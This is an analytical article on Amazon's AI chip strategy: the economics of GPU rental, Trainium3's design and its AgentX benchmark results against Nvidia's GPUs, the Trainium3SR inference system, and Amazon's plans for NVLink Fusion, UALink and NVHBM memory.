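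The evidence from older chips is more mixed. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that neocloud customers were paying an average of $2.74 an hour in mid-October for an H100, a chip from 2022, while the typical advertised price was $3.53. DoNews wrote that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for H100-generation chips at twice the original price. That is hard to reconcile with $2.74 unless the original contracts were unusually cheap, so Nvidia may have been describing selected deals. Still, customers are paying substantial prices for a design several years old, which suggests that the shortage is real.

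A Blackwell Ultra GPU rented out 70% of the time at $10.85 an hour would bring AWS about $66,500 a year, more than the estimated $59,000 cost of the GPU and its share of Nvidia's other equipment. The building and power supply raise the cost to about $107,000. To recover that in five years, AWS would need to charge roughly $3.50 an hour, before electricity, staff and interest. On that basis, rents could fall by about two-thirds and AWS would still recover its investment in five years. For a Rubin GPU, at $170,000 for a complete site, AWS would need to charge about $5.50 an hour.

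That is a wide margin, but rents have fallen that far before. Renting an H100 cost about $8 an hour in 2023 and little more than $2 by 2025, as supply caught up and newer chips arrived. AWS cut some GPU prices by up to 45% in June 2025, then raised some by about 15% in January 2026, when GPUs were scarce again.

AWS doesn't appear to be overbuilding for the demand visible in late 2026. Its sales are accelerating, rental prices are high, and customers have reserved most of the next two years' capacity. The risk of overbuilding is greater for the GPUs that arrive in 2028. The shortage may have eased by then, so those GPUs could be the first in the plan to arrive when customers have other options. AWS will also have to buy many of them before it knows whether the labs can meet their commitments.

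## Amazon's own Trainium chips and why it still buys from Nvidia

The two main families of AI chip in AWS data centers are Nvidia's GPUs and Trainium, which Annapurna Labs designs for Amazon. By one outside estimate, a Trainium3 chip costs less than half as much to own and run as a Blackwell Ultra GPU, and in one test it did about the same amount of work. If Trainium3 had that advantage for every kind of work, Amazon would have little reason to buy 2 million more GPUs.

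### How Trainium differs from a GPU

Both chips spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. A Trainium3 chip has eight cores, each with several engines built for different kinds of arithmetic. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* lists a tensor engine for multiplying matrices, vector and scalar engines for the simpler calculations in between, and hardware for combining results across chips. Each core also has up to 32 megabytes of SRAM, a very fast memory built into the chip.

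The core works on one tile, or rectangular block of a matrix, at a time. A data-movement engine copies the tile from high-bandwidth memory into SRAM. The tensor engine, a grid of small multipliers, then holds one set of numbers in place while another flows through, so each number read from memory is used in many multiplications. The other engines finish the step while the next tile loads. Software called a compiler plans most of this schedule before the model runs.

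A GPU instead runs thousands of small programs, called threads, and switches between them whenever some are waiting for data. This suits irregular work that can't be planned in advance. Nvidia has added matrix hardware to its GPUs since 2017. In *AWS Challenger*, a technical study for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) described these additions as fixes for one bottleneck after another. They argued that Trainium's design suits AI better because it was built around tiles from the start. In their tests, Trainium3 reached its full memory speed even when moving small pieces of data, which they said Nvidia's GPUs can't do. Annapurna's engineers taught them the architecture and helped validate the experiments, so the study wasn't fully independent.

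A single Trainium3 chip is much less powerful on paper than a Blackwell Ultra GPU. It has half the memory (144 gigabytes against 288) and about 60% of the memory bandwidth. At FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits, it has about half the computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*. Amazon makes up for this by putting up to 144 chips in one system, called an UltraServer, while Nvidia's rack holds 72 GPUs. At that size, the two systems have the same total memory and almost the same FP8 computing power, about 360 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). But Blackwell Ultra runs much faster at FP4, which uses four bits per number, and Trainium3 doesn't, so Nvidia's rack has about three times the computing power in that format.

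Between Trainium2 and Trainium3, the links between chips changed more than the chips themselves. Trainium2 connected each chip directly to a few neighbors in a three-dimensional grid of 64 chips spread over two racks, according to SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium2 Specifications Overview*, so a message to a distant chip had to pass through others. This is a disadvantage for mixture-of-experts models, which divide their parameters into many experts and send each token to only a few of them, which could be on any chip. Trainium3 uses switches instead, as Nvidia does, and data can cross between chips in less than 10 microseconds, according to Futuriom's *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (2025). To connect UltraServers to each other, AWS uses the same EFA network as it does for GPUs.

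### Why CUDA is hard to leave

CUDA is the software that developers have used to program Nvidia's GPUs since 2007. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a free programming framework that calls ready-made CUDA routines for each calculation, so they never write CUDA code themselves. Researchers and companies have written a great many of these routines, along with tools for finding errors and slow steps. A new AI technique usually works on Nvidia GPUs the day its inventors publish it, because they developed it on those GPUs.

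SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* argued that these outside developers, rather than Nvidia's own engineers, keep customers on CUDA. Amazon therefore can't catch up just by hiring more programmers. It has begun to publish most of its Neuron software so that outsiders can improve it too.

Amazon has made Trainium easier to use, but it started a long way behind. At Trainium3's launch, programmers could group its eight cores only in ones or twos, which suited the experts at Amazon and Anthropic. Most researchers prefer to treat the whole chip as a single device, and AWS didn't plan to support that until mid-2026. Developers also once had to add special commands to their training programs. By October 2026 they could run ordinary PyTorch code, according to *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026). Chen and Patel spent a couple of weeks with Trainium3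 racks and liked the experience, but they ran into several bugs and judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

CUDA matters most for research, where people change a model's design constantly and need every unusual operation to work. It matters much less for inference, because a company that serves one model to millions of users can justify spending weeks adapting it to a cheaper chip. AI may also make companies less dependent on CUDA, because coding agents can do some of the adapting. Chen and Patel credited such agents with speeding up Amazon's software work.

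### Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4

The table lists figures per chip. The Trainium4 figures are targets, calculated from the multiples of Trainium3 that Garman gave at re:Invent on December 1, 2026.

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (targets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | December 2024 | December 2025 | Second half of 2027 |
| Computing power | 1.3 petaflops at FP8 | 2.5 petaflops at FP8 or FP4 | About 25 petaflops at FP4 |
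| Memory | 96 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 TB per second | 4.9 TB per second | About 25 TB per second |
| Largest scale-up system | 64 chips | 144 chips | Unconfirmed |

Each Trainium3 chip is only about twice as powerful as a Trainium2 chip, but the system grew too. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) reports that a full Trainium3 system has up to 4.4 times the computing power of a Trainium2 system.

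Amazon has raised its goals for Trainium4. In December 2025 it promised at least six times Trainium3's computing power at FP4, three times at FP8 and four times the memory bandwidth. According to Haranas, Garman said a year later that the chip was performing better than expected and would deliver ten times the FP4 computing power, five times the bandwidth and twice the memory. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) lists the Trainium4 preview among the conference's announcements.

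The tenfold gain applies only to FP4, the format in which Trainium3 is weakest, so customers who train in more precise formats can expect a much smaller gain. Garman also said Trainium4 would be twice as power-efficient. If he meant FP4 calculations per watt, each chip would draw five times as much electricity as a Trainium3. That is hard to believe, so he was probably using a broader measure of efficiency.

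If Trainium4 meets its targets, it will have as much memory as a Rubin GPU and slightly more than Rubin's 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, but only about half of the 50 petaflops that Nvidia advertises for Rubin at FP4. It would be the first Trainium chip to match a current Nvidia GPU on memory. But AWS doesn't expect it until more than half a year into the Nvidia plan, around the time Nvidia intends to release Rubin Ultra, so it can't replace many of the GPUs due in 2027.

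### Trainium3SR and faster answers

Amazon's bigger surprise at the conference was Trainium3SR, a system for generating answers faster. According to LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026), it combines the existing Trainium3 chip with new chips that hold large amounts of SRAM.

Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, shows why memory speed matters. Ergo, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). At FP4, those 55 billion take up 27.5 gigabytes. One Trainium3 chip can read that much from its memory about 180 times a second, so without shortcuts it can generate at most about 180 tokens a second for one user, however fast it calculates. Spreading the model over more chips raises the limit, but the chips then lose time exchanging results.

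SRAM removes most of the wait because the data is already on the chip. In a Trainium3SR system, the Trainium3 chips process the prompt and the SRAM chips generate the answer. Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the SRAM chips, according to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026). For an agent that takes 50 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each, generation time would fall from about two minutes to 23 seconds. LeMagIT reported that the new memory is 58 times faster but output is only five times faster, probably because calculations and the links between chips then limit the speed.

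The disadvantage of SRAM is capacity, because it takes up far more silicon per bit than ordinary memory. Even a Cerebras chip, which is as large as a dinner plate, holds only 44 gigabytes, and all of Ergo's parameters would fill about 13 of them. An SRAM system is therefore expensive for the number of users it serves and makes sense mainly for customers who will pay extra for speed. Nvidia is pursuing the same customers with its Groq hardware.

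AWS also has to decide in advance how many SRAM chips to install. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) pointed out that software can shift GPUs between reading prompts and generating answers from hour to hour, while changing the proportions in a fleet of dedicated chips can take months of rewiring. AWS has started cautiously, with a limited preview of Trainium3SR. The speed figures so far come from Amazon and are for its own model.

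### The size of the Trainium business

AWS had deployed more than 1 million Trainium chips by December 2025, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* (2025). In February 2026, Jassy said AWS had installed 1.4 million of the Trainium2 generation alone. Each Trainium2 chip is much less powerful than an Nvidia GPU, so this number isn't directly comparable to the 2 million GPUs in the Nvidia plan. In FP8 computing power, 1.4 million Trainium2 chips equal about 360,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

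Amazon doesn't report Trainium's revenue separately. Jassy said in February that Trainium and Graviton together brought in more than $10 billion a year. In his April shareholder letter, he put the figure for all of Amazon's chips, including Nitro, above $20 billion, when AWS's total revenue was about $150 billion a year. He estimated that the chip figure would be about $50 billion if Amazon sold its chips outright, as Nvidia does, though this depends on the price Amazon assumes it would charge itself.

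Growth since then looks very fast. Customers' commitments to spend on Trainium and Graviton reportedly rose more than 20-fold in the year to October, and Amazon said its chips had saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter. Neither figure separates the two products, and the savings figure depends on Amazon's undisclosed assumption about what customers would otherwise have paid.

Anthropic is the most important Trainium customer. In October 2025 AWS opened Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips whose best-known site is in Indiana, and expected Anthropic to be using more than 1 million of the chips by the end of that year. Anthropic also runs Claude for its customers on Trainium2 and Trainium3. Chen and Patel noted that it uses the chips for reinforcement learning too, specifically for rollouts. In this stage a model attempts tasks, which is closer to inference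 than to the rest of training. OpenAI is the other very large customer, with a commitment of about 2 gigawatts. Amazon has also named customers that use far less, such as the video company Decart and the Japanese office-equipment maker Ricoh.

Amazon is also a large user of Trainium. In late 2025 it said Trainium processed most of the tokens on Bedrock. Bedrock customers choose a model rather than a server, so AWS can decide which chip runs it.

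Until now, customers could only use Trainium by renting it from AWS. Jassy said in October that customers kept asking for it elsewhere and that Amazon intended to offer it outside AWS at the end of 2027. Amazon had prepared for this in December 2025, when it moved Annapurna out of AWS and into a new organization under Peter DeSantis, who reports directly to Jassy. Xie and colleagues expect outside sales to do well because competitors charge such large markups.

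### What the same work costs on each chip

Amazon said in 2024 that Trainium2 gave 30% to 40% better value than the GPU servers it then offered. Koparkar (2026) reported in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that token costs were 35 times lower with Nvidia's Vera Rubin than with Blackwell Ultra. That figure comes from Nvidia's own measurements of coding agents at work.

The best outside evidence on Trainium3 comes from AgentX, an open-source test that SemiAnalysis launched in August 2026. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents the test as a response to the rapid growth of long, multi-step AI tasks. The test replays people's real sessions with a coding agent and measures how many tokens a system handles for each dollar it costs to own and run. Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results on November 25.

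SemiAnalysis estimates that a hyperscaler pays $1.05 an hour for a Trainium3 chip and $2.31 for a Blackwell Ultra GPU in a 72-GPU rack, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). At its best setting, each Trainium3 chip also did 4% more work per hour than the GPU, so it does about 2.3 times as much work for the same money.

The advantage depends on how quickly each user receives an answer. The table compares how much work one Trainium3 chip and one Blackwell Ultra GPU did, calculated from the hourly costs and the ratios in Faisal (2026), *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*.

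| Speed for each user | Trainium3's work per dollar | Trainium3's work per chip |
|---|---|---|
| About 140 tokens per second | 1.98 times the GPU's | 90% of the GPU's |
| About 190 | 2.18 times | 99% |
| About 250 | 2.28 times | 104% |
| About 350 | 2.01 times | 91% |

The two chips perform almost equally, so nearly all of Trainium3's advantage comes from its lower price. Much of the price difference is probably Nvidia's profit. At the gross margin Nvidia expects for the quarter ending in January 2027, GPU equipment that sells for $59,000 costs Nvidia about $17,000 to make. Amazon avoids that markup by designing its own chip, but it has to pay for the design.

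The chips do similar amounts of work, which is surprising because a Trainium3 chip has much less computing power at FP4, the format used in the test. The type of work may explain this. According to Faisal, the typical request contained about 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. Nearly all of the input repeated earlier steps, and SemiAnalysis calculated that a system could reuse up to 99% of it from the KV cache. The chips therefore had little new text to process, so raw computing power mattered less than it would for a customer who constantly submits new documents.

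Trainium3 was also slower to start answering. Nine out of ten answers began within 4.5 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds on Nvidia's system. An extra 2.7 seconds at every step could add more than two minutes to a 50-step task, though most waits would be shorter. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this weakness.

The results are a preview and may change, and the hourly costs are estimates of what the owner pays, not rental prices. At $2.31 an hour, a Blackwell Ultra GPU would cost about $101,000 over five years of continuous use, close to the $107,000 that Nvidia's own figures imply for the GPU and its share of a data center. A Trainium3 chip would cost $46,000 over the same period. If AWS could do the work of 2 million Blackwell Ultra GPUs on the same number of Trainium3 chips, it would save about $110 billion.

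Most of the coming GPUs will probably be Rubin, however, and how Trainium3 compares with Rubin is much less certain. SemiAnalysis puts a Rubin GPU at $3.61 an hour in *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*, 56% more than Blackwell Ultra. If Garman's figure of two and a half times the inference performance held in AgentX, Rubin would do 1.6 times as much work per dollar as Blackwell Ultra, and Trainium3 would still do roughly 25% to 40% more per dollar than Rubin. But Faisal reported that Nvidia's own AgentX results show Rubin producing 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3.

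The two estimates differ by a factor of more than four, and Nvidia's own numbers are inconsistent. A 35-fold saving over Blackwell Ultra would put Rubin at least 15 times ahead of Trainium3, not 3.3 times. Nvidia's larger figure is a maximum, probably from a speed at which Blackwell Ultra performs especially badly. Chen and colleagues ranked Trainium3 ahead of every chip in the test except Vera Rubin, so Rubin is probably better value for this kind of work, but nobody outside Nvidia has established by how much. There is no comparable public test of Trainium3 against either GPU for training.

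### Four reasons to buy both

The simplest explanation is that customers ask for Nvidia. A company whose engineers have spent years writing software for CUDA wants to rent a machine that runs it, and if AWS has none available, it can go to Microsoft, Google or a neocloud. OpenAI's first AWS contract was specifically for Nvidia GPUs. At re:Invent, Garman gave several reasons why customers run Nvidia's chips on AWS, including security, a reliable network and having their other data and programs close by. These reasons explain why a customer would choose AWS over another cloud, not why it would choose a GPU over Trainium, but they show that Amazon sees renting out Nvidia's chips as a business worth competing for.

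A chip shortage also helps explain why Amazon still buys from Nvidia. Jassy said customers were "gobbling" up new capacity almost as fast as AWS could install it, D'Innocenzio reported. AWS can't simply order more Trainium chips instead of GPUs, because Trainium3 and Nvidia's Rubin both depend on Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's advanced factories and on the same three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia has already reserved much of that capacity, so buying GPUs gives Amazon access to production it might not get for its own chip.

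This explanation is weaker if electricity is the real limit. AWS would then do best to fill each site with whichever chip does more work per watt, which is Rubin according to Nvidia's figures. A power shortage could therefore push AWS toward Nvidia even if it had plenty of Trainium chips.

GPUs can also do more kinds of work. They run scientific simulations, video and graphics as well as AI, and they usually run a new type of model before anyone has adapted it to Trainium. This flexibility is worth paying for because a cloud company doesn't know what its customers will want in 2030. GPUs have the greatest advantage in flexibility over highly specialized hardware such as the SRAM chips in Trainium3SR. Trainium3 itself can train models, process prompts and generate answers, so AWS can move it between these jobs too, as long as the software is ready.

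Bargaining power is the hardest explanation to check. A buyer with a good alternative can ask for a lower price, and a 5% discount on an estimated $227 billion order would save Amazon more than $11 billion. But Nvidia has little reason to offer a discount while GPUs are scarce. Trainium should give Amazon more influence over prices once the shortage ends, perhaps in time for the GPUs due in 2028.

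Customer demand and the chip shortage probably explain most of the order. Either alone would make Amazon buy many GPUs in 2027, even if Trainium were cheaper for every task it could do. Flexibility helps explain why Amazon is willing to plan two years ahead.

### Is Amazon too dependent on Nvidia?

The order can be read as a sign that Trainium has fallen short. Amazon has been designing AI chips for years, yet it may spend a third or more of its capital budget on a competitor's chips. The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* called AWS a "laggard" in AI chips. Amazon has also invested billions in both of Trainium's giant customers, so their contracts are weaker evidence of the chip's appeal than an ordinary customer's would be. Anthropic, the more experienced of the two, also uses Google's chips and has agreed to rent Nvidia's through Microsoft.

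The other view is that Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs serve different demand. Amazon has promised OpenAI and Anthropic up to 7 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, almost as much as the estimated 7.4 gigawatts for the 2 million GPUs. Amazon would be unlikely to build on that scale if it had lost faith in Trainium. AWS also installs AI chips at more than twice the pace the August plan requires, which leaves room for many Trainium chips.

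Bedrock is the best evidence for this second view. AWS mostly uses Trainium when it chooses the chip, but many customers who choose for themselves want Nvidia. This suggests that Trainium is good value for running models at scale but that its software still deters people who have to program it themselves. The two views are partly compatible, because better software would move some customers from Nvidia's GPUs to Trainium.

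If Nvidia supplied fewer GPUs than AWS wanted, AWS could run more of Bedrock on Trainium without most customers noticing. It could do little for customers who rent GPU servers directly, short of persuading them to rewrite their software. Amazon has therefore reduced its dependence on Nvidia for Bedrock but not for GPU rentals. It also plans to use Nvidia's interconnect technology in Trainium4, through NVLink Fusion, so its own chips may come to rely on Nvidia too.

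Amazon already knows some of the facts that would help settle the argument. If Trainium were falling short, AWS would have unsold Trainium capacity, or be discounting it heavily, while its GPUs were fully booked, and it would be moving Bedrock onto the new GPUs. If the two chips serve different demand, both should stay sold out and Bedrock should remain mostly on Trainium. Jassy wrote in April that Trainium2 was largely sold out and Trainium3 nearly so, which favors the different-demand explanation, although two customers could account for most of those sales.

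A publicly verifiable AgentX comparison of Rubin and Trainium3 would show whether Amazon gives up much performance by using its own chip. A good independent test of training would be even more useful, since CUDA's advantage is greatest in training.

Sales outside AWS may be the clearest evidence of how well Trainium competes, because those buyers could choose any chip and Amazon couldn't bundle Trainium with its cloud. It will be hard to argue that Trainium has failed if companies Amazon hasn't invested in buy large numbers from late 2027, but the skeptics will have a stronger case if the main buyers are again Anthropic and OpenAI.

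## Connecting Trainium chips to Nvidia's GPUs and memory

Amazon has agreed to work with two Nvidia technologies, the NVLink connection and NVHBM memory, for its own AI chips. The companies said Trainium4 would be the first Trainium chip to support NVLink, but they haven't said which Trainium chip, if any, will use NVHBM. In December 2026, AWS described Trainium4 with Amazon's own NeuronLink connections, so the NVLink plan may have changed.

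### Why the links between chips limit speed

The 1.1 trillion parameters of Amazon's Ergo model take up 550 gigabytes at four bits each. Four 144-gigabyte Trainium3 chips could barely hold them, leaving 26 gigabytes for the KV caches of everyone using the model, so serving many people at once takes more chips.

Engineers can give each chip a few consecutive layers and pass each token's results from one chip to the next. This creates little traffic, but only one chip works on a given token at a time, so the user doesn't get an answer any sooner. To speed up each answer, engineers divide every layer among the chips, which must then combine their partial results before the next layer can start. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Ergo, engineers can also put different experts on different chips, which adds traffic.

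Suppose a group of chips serves 750 users and produces one token for each at every step. If 8,000 two-byte numbers represent each token, a chip might have to send 12 megabytes in one exchange. Suppose also that a step needs 100 exchanges, plus 5 milliseconds for calculation and reading memory. The table compares two of a Trainium3 chip's connections, using bandwidths from SemiAnalysis.

| | Scale-up link | Usual scale-out connection |
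|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth in one direction | 1.2 TB per second | 25 GB per second |
| Time for one exchange | 10 microseconds | 480 microseconds |
| Time for 100 exchanges | 1 millisecond | 48 milliseconds |
| Whole step | 6 milliseconds | 53 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second for each user | 167 | 19 |

Real software can hide some of the waiting by calculating and sending data at the same time, but it can't easily hide a gap this large, so engineers try to keep the busiest exchanges inside the scale-up system.

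More bandwidth helps less once the link is fast. Doubling the scale-up link to 2.4 terabytes per second would save half a millisecond per step and raise the speed by 9%, to 182 tokens per second. The number of switches a message passes through also matters, because each one adds delay, and an extra 10 microseconds per exchange would add a millisecond to the step.

The number of connected chips matters too, mainly for the largest models. SemiAnalysis judged that 64 Trainium3 chips were enough to generate answers from models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, and expected 144 chips to offer a clear benefit only for models above 4 trillion.

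### What NVLink Fusion supplies

A company that designs an AI chip still needs a way to connect dozens of them, and a rack that can power and cool them. Nvidia estimated that developing all this could take several years and cost up to billions of dollars. Nvidia has reason to emphasize the difficulty because it sells an alternative, but Trainium3 shows that the work is difficult. The switches available when Trainium3 launched had too few ports, so Amazon needed 368 of them for the first version of its 144-chip system, by SemiAnalysis' count. A message between distant chips could take four hops. Amazon planned to replace these switches with larger ones as they became available.

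NVLink Fusion offers most of that equipment ready-made. Its central part is a chiplet, a small piece of silicon that the customer builds into its own chip package to connect it to NVLink. Nvidia's switches join up to 72 of these packages, each with 3.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The chips can read and write one another's memory directly, and the switches can add up partial results before passing them on, so each chip receives less data. Nvidia also provides its MGX rack design and access to its network of suppliers.

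Nvidia advertises up to three times the inference performance from connecting 72 accelerators. According to a footnote, this figure comes from comparing 72 connected Nvidia GPUs with groups of eight. The comparison is evidence for large scale-up systems in general, and Amazon already has one with 144 chips. Nvidia hasn't published a comparison of NVLink with NeuronLink.

Amazon would still design the part that does the calculations, along with the compiler and other software that run on it. It would also keep its Graviton processors, Nitro cards and EFA network, since NVLink Fusion customers can choose how much of the package to use. SemiAnalysis reported that Trainium3 already relies on outside companies: Alchip turns Annapurna's design into a physical layout, and Synopsys licenses the circuits for the chip's links. NVLink Fusion would add Nvidia, a direct competitor, to Trainium's suppliers.

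The companies' December 2025 plan for Trainium4 covered MGX racks and the sixth generation of NVLink. NVIDIA's announcement included no delivery date, price or number of chips. In August 2026, NVIDIA repeated that Annapurna "will support" NVLink Fusion, starting with Trainium4.

### Shared racks, separate software

AWS has already installed many MGX racks with Nvidia GPUs. If Trainium4 fits the same racks, AWS can prepare a room for either chip and decide later which to install. If a shortage delayed the GPUs, AWS could install any available Trainium racks instead of leaving the room empty. Technicians could also use many of the same spare parts and repair procedures for both.

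But the shared design has drawbacks. Nvidia's 72-chip racks need liquid cooling, while SemiAnalysis expected most of the Trainium3 chips installed in 2026 to go into air-cooled racks, which fit in older buildings. Amazon also designed some of its Trainium3 racks so that technicians can replace a switch tray while the chips keep working, whereas on Nvidia's racks they have to stop all work first. Amazon may be able to adapt MGX, but the more it changes the design, the less development time it saves.

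Customers can't treat the chips as interchangeable just because they share a rack. A developer can run much the same PyTorch program on both, but must rewrite any custom CUDA routines for Trainium, which works on tiles rather than threads.

It's also unclear how closely the two kinds of chip would work together. Converge Digest wrote of "flexible, mixed GPU–ASIC clusters" (an ASIC, such as Trainium, is a chip designed for a particular purpose). That could mean Trainium chips and GPUs are in separate racks in one building, or that they connect to the same NVLink switches. Nvidia's August statement that the technology "would allow" the chips to work together fits either meaning.

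Splitting each layer of a model between Trainium chips and GPUs would rarely make sense, even if both were connected to the same switches. They calculate at different speeds, so the faster chips would spend much of their time waiting. Using one kind of chip to process prompts and the other to generate answers would be more practical. AWS can already do this over EFA, and NVLink would mainly speed up the transfer of the KV cache between the two kinds of chip.

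### NeuronLink, NVLink or both?

Two days after Garman presented Trainium4 at re:Invent 2026, AWS gave more technical details in a second keynote. The chip's NeuronLink will have twice the bandwidth of Trainium3's, and a single system will connect up to 1,152 chips, according to *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a report from Las Vegas by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Garman didn't mention NVLink in the remarks on Trainium4 that Haranas published.

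These figures don't match the NVLink Fusion system that Nvidia described. NAND Research listed Trainium3's NeuronLink at up to 2.5 terabytes per second per chip, so doubling it would give about 5 terabytes per second. NVLink 6 offers 3.6, and Nvidia normally counts both directions, as Amazon's figure does. The planned NeuronLink system is also 16 times as large as a 72-chip NVLink system. So AWS was almost certainly describing a version of Trainium4 without NVLink, rather than using its own brand name for Nvidia's equipment.

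The most likely explanation is that Amazon is developing two versions of Trainium4. SemiAnalysis reported in December 2025 that one design used NVLink and another used UALink, an open standard. It warned that the NVLink version could be delayed because the chiplet needs extra testing and most of the Nvidia engineers with the right skills would be busy with Vera Rubin. In that case, the version without NVLink would arrive in the second half of 2027, and the NVLink version would follow.

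Amazon may also have dropped NVLink. It now expects its own links to be faster and to connect far more chips, which removes much of the technical reason for using Nvidia's. But Nvidia repeated the Trainium4 plan only three months before the conference, and neither company has announced a change, so a separate, later version with NVLink seems more likely than a cancellation. Amazon has given no volume for that version, so it may be a small part of Trainium4 production.

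The 1,152 chips probably won't all have equally fast connections to one another. On Trainium3, only 16 of each chip's 144 active data lanes lead to the neighboring rack, so engineers have to keep most of the traffic inside one rack. A system that fills many racks is likely to have similarly limited connections between them. The system would still help with training, where engineers can more easily arrange the work so that little data crosses between racks.

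### UALink, the open alternative

UALink, short for Ultra Accelerator Link, is a scale-up standard that any company can build into its chips or switches. The group that develops it includes AMD, Google, Microsoft, Meta and AWS. The first version, published in April 2025, allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one system. That is slightly fewer than AWS plans to connect with NeuronLink, so if Trainium4 uses UALink, AWS must be extending it or using a later version.

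| | NeuronLink | NVLink Fusion | UALink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Amazon | Nvidia | A group of companies |
| Largest system | 144 chips, with 1,152 planned | 72 chips | 1,024 chips in the first version |
| Switch makers | Several | Nvidia | Any company |
| Connects to Nvidia GPUs | No | Yes | No |

Amazon can use UALink inside NeuronLink because NeuronLink is its name for a whole network rather than for one kind of cable or signal. On Trainium3, NeuronLink first used PCIe, the standard that connects parts inside ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis reported that AWS intended to replace the PCIe switches in racks already in its data centers with UALink switches.

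UALink's advantage over NVLink is competition among suppliers. Only Nvidia makes NVLink switches, but if one company's UALink switch is late or expensive, Amazon can buy another that follows the same standard. AWS already took this approach with Trainium3, when it had a Broadcom switch ready in case its first choice was unavailable.

NVLink has the advantage of already working at scale. It is in its sixth generation, and Nvidia has tested the chips, switches and racks together, while UALink still lacked large switches of its own at the end of 2025. An open standard also leaves more of the testing to the buyer. Amazon has the engineers to do that testing, so UALink suits Amazon better than it would suit a small chip company.

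Smaller companies are choosing NVLink Fusion. Holloway (2026) reported in *d-Matrix to use Nvidia NVLink Fusion tech in AI servers* that the chip startup d-Matrix would use it to connect its Raptor chips. Schilling wrote in *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion* that the South Korean companies Rebellions and SK Telecom are doing the same with their own AI chips. More customers give Nvidia a reason to keep developing the program, but they don't add another supplier for Amazon.

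### How HBM works and what a custom version changes

Thousands of tiny vertical wires run through the memory dies in an HBM stack. The base die at the bottom connects the stack to the accelerator. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a Micron stack with 12 memory dies of 3 gigabytes each, for a total of 36 gigabytes. Trainium3 has four stacks of that size, which give it 144 gigabytes.

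In the standard design, the memory maker supplies the stack, and the accelerator's designer supplies the memory controller, a circuit on the accelerator that decides when to read, write and refresh each part of the memory. An industry body called JEDEC defines the connection between the stack and the accelerator so that one accelerator can work with several companies' memory. To make that possible, the connection is very wide and relatively slow. HBM4 uses more than 2,000 signal pins per stack, according to Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026), and the circuits that drive them take up valuable space at the edges of the accelerator.

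A custom base die can do some of this work. If the controller moves into the base die, the connection to the accelerator no longer has to follow the memory standard. Designers can then use fewer, faster wires and use the space they save for compute units or more SRAM.

The chip designer Marvell proposed a similar custom HBM before Nvidia, in December 2024, and claimed it would leave room for up to 25% more logic or up to 33% more memory stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Marvell develops custom HBM memory solutions*. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) expected custom base dies to arrive with HBM4 and named OpenAI and AMD among the companies planning custom memory.

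### What Nvidia has disclosed about NVHBM

Nvidia designs the NVHBM base die, including the controller and the link to the accelerator, and memory makers build the stacks. Counterpoint Research expects all three large memory companies to take part, though Nvidia hasn't named any. Nvidia compares NVHBM with HBM4E, the next version of standard HBM.

| | Nvidia's claim, compared with HBM4E |
|---|---|
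| Memory bandwidth | Up to 30% more |
| Power used by the memory | 15% less |
| Area for the memory interface | Up to 67% less |
| Area for calculation on the accelerator | Up to 25% more |
| Overall performance per accelerator | 30% more |

Counterpoint Research found that outsiders could check only the 67% reduction, because it followed from the number of pins. HBM4E wasn't on sale when Nvidia made the comparison. Memory makers were still sending out samples, with a launch expected in 2027, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*.

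Memory uses only part of an accelerator's electricity, so the overall power saving is smaller than the saving in memory power. Nvidia calculated that a one-gigawatt data center with 2,000-watt accelerators could fit up to 15,000 more. That is a gain of up to 3%, since one gigawatt would run 500,000 such accelerators if they used all the power. Nvidia attributes the 30% overall improvement to bandwidth, area and power combined, but extra bandwidth alone could produce it in work that depends entirely on memory speed. The benefit for processing long prompts, which is usually limited by calculation speed, would depend much more on how Amazon used the extra space.

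Amazon and Nvidia both worded their statements cautiously. Amazon said NVHBM "would give" Trainium faster memory. Nvidia wrote that Annapurna "will work" on the technology, which commits Amazon to a collaboration but not to a product. Annapurna's vice president, Nafea Bshara, spoke only of benefits to "future AWS infrastructure designs".

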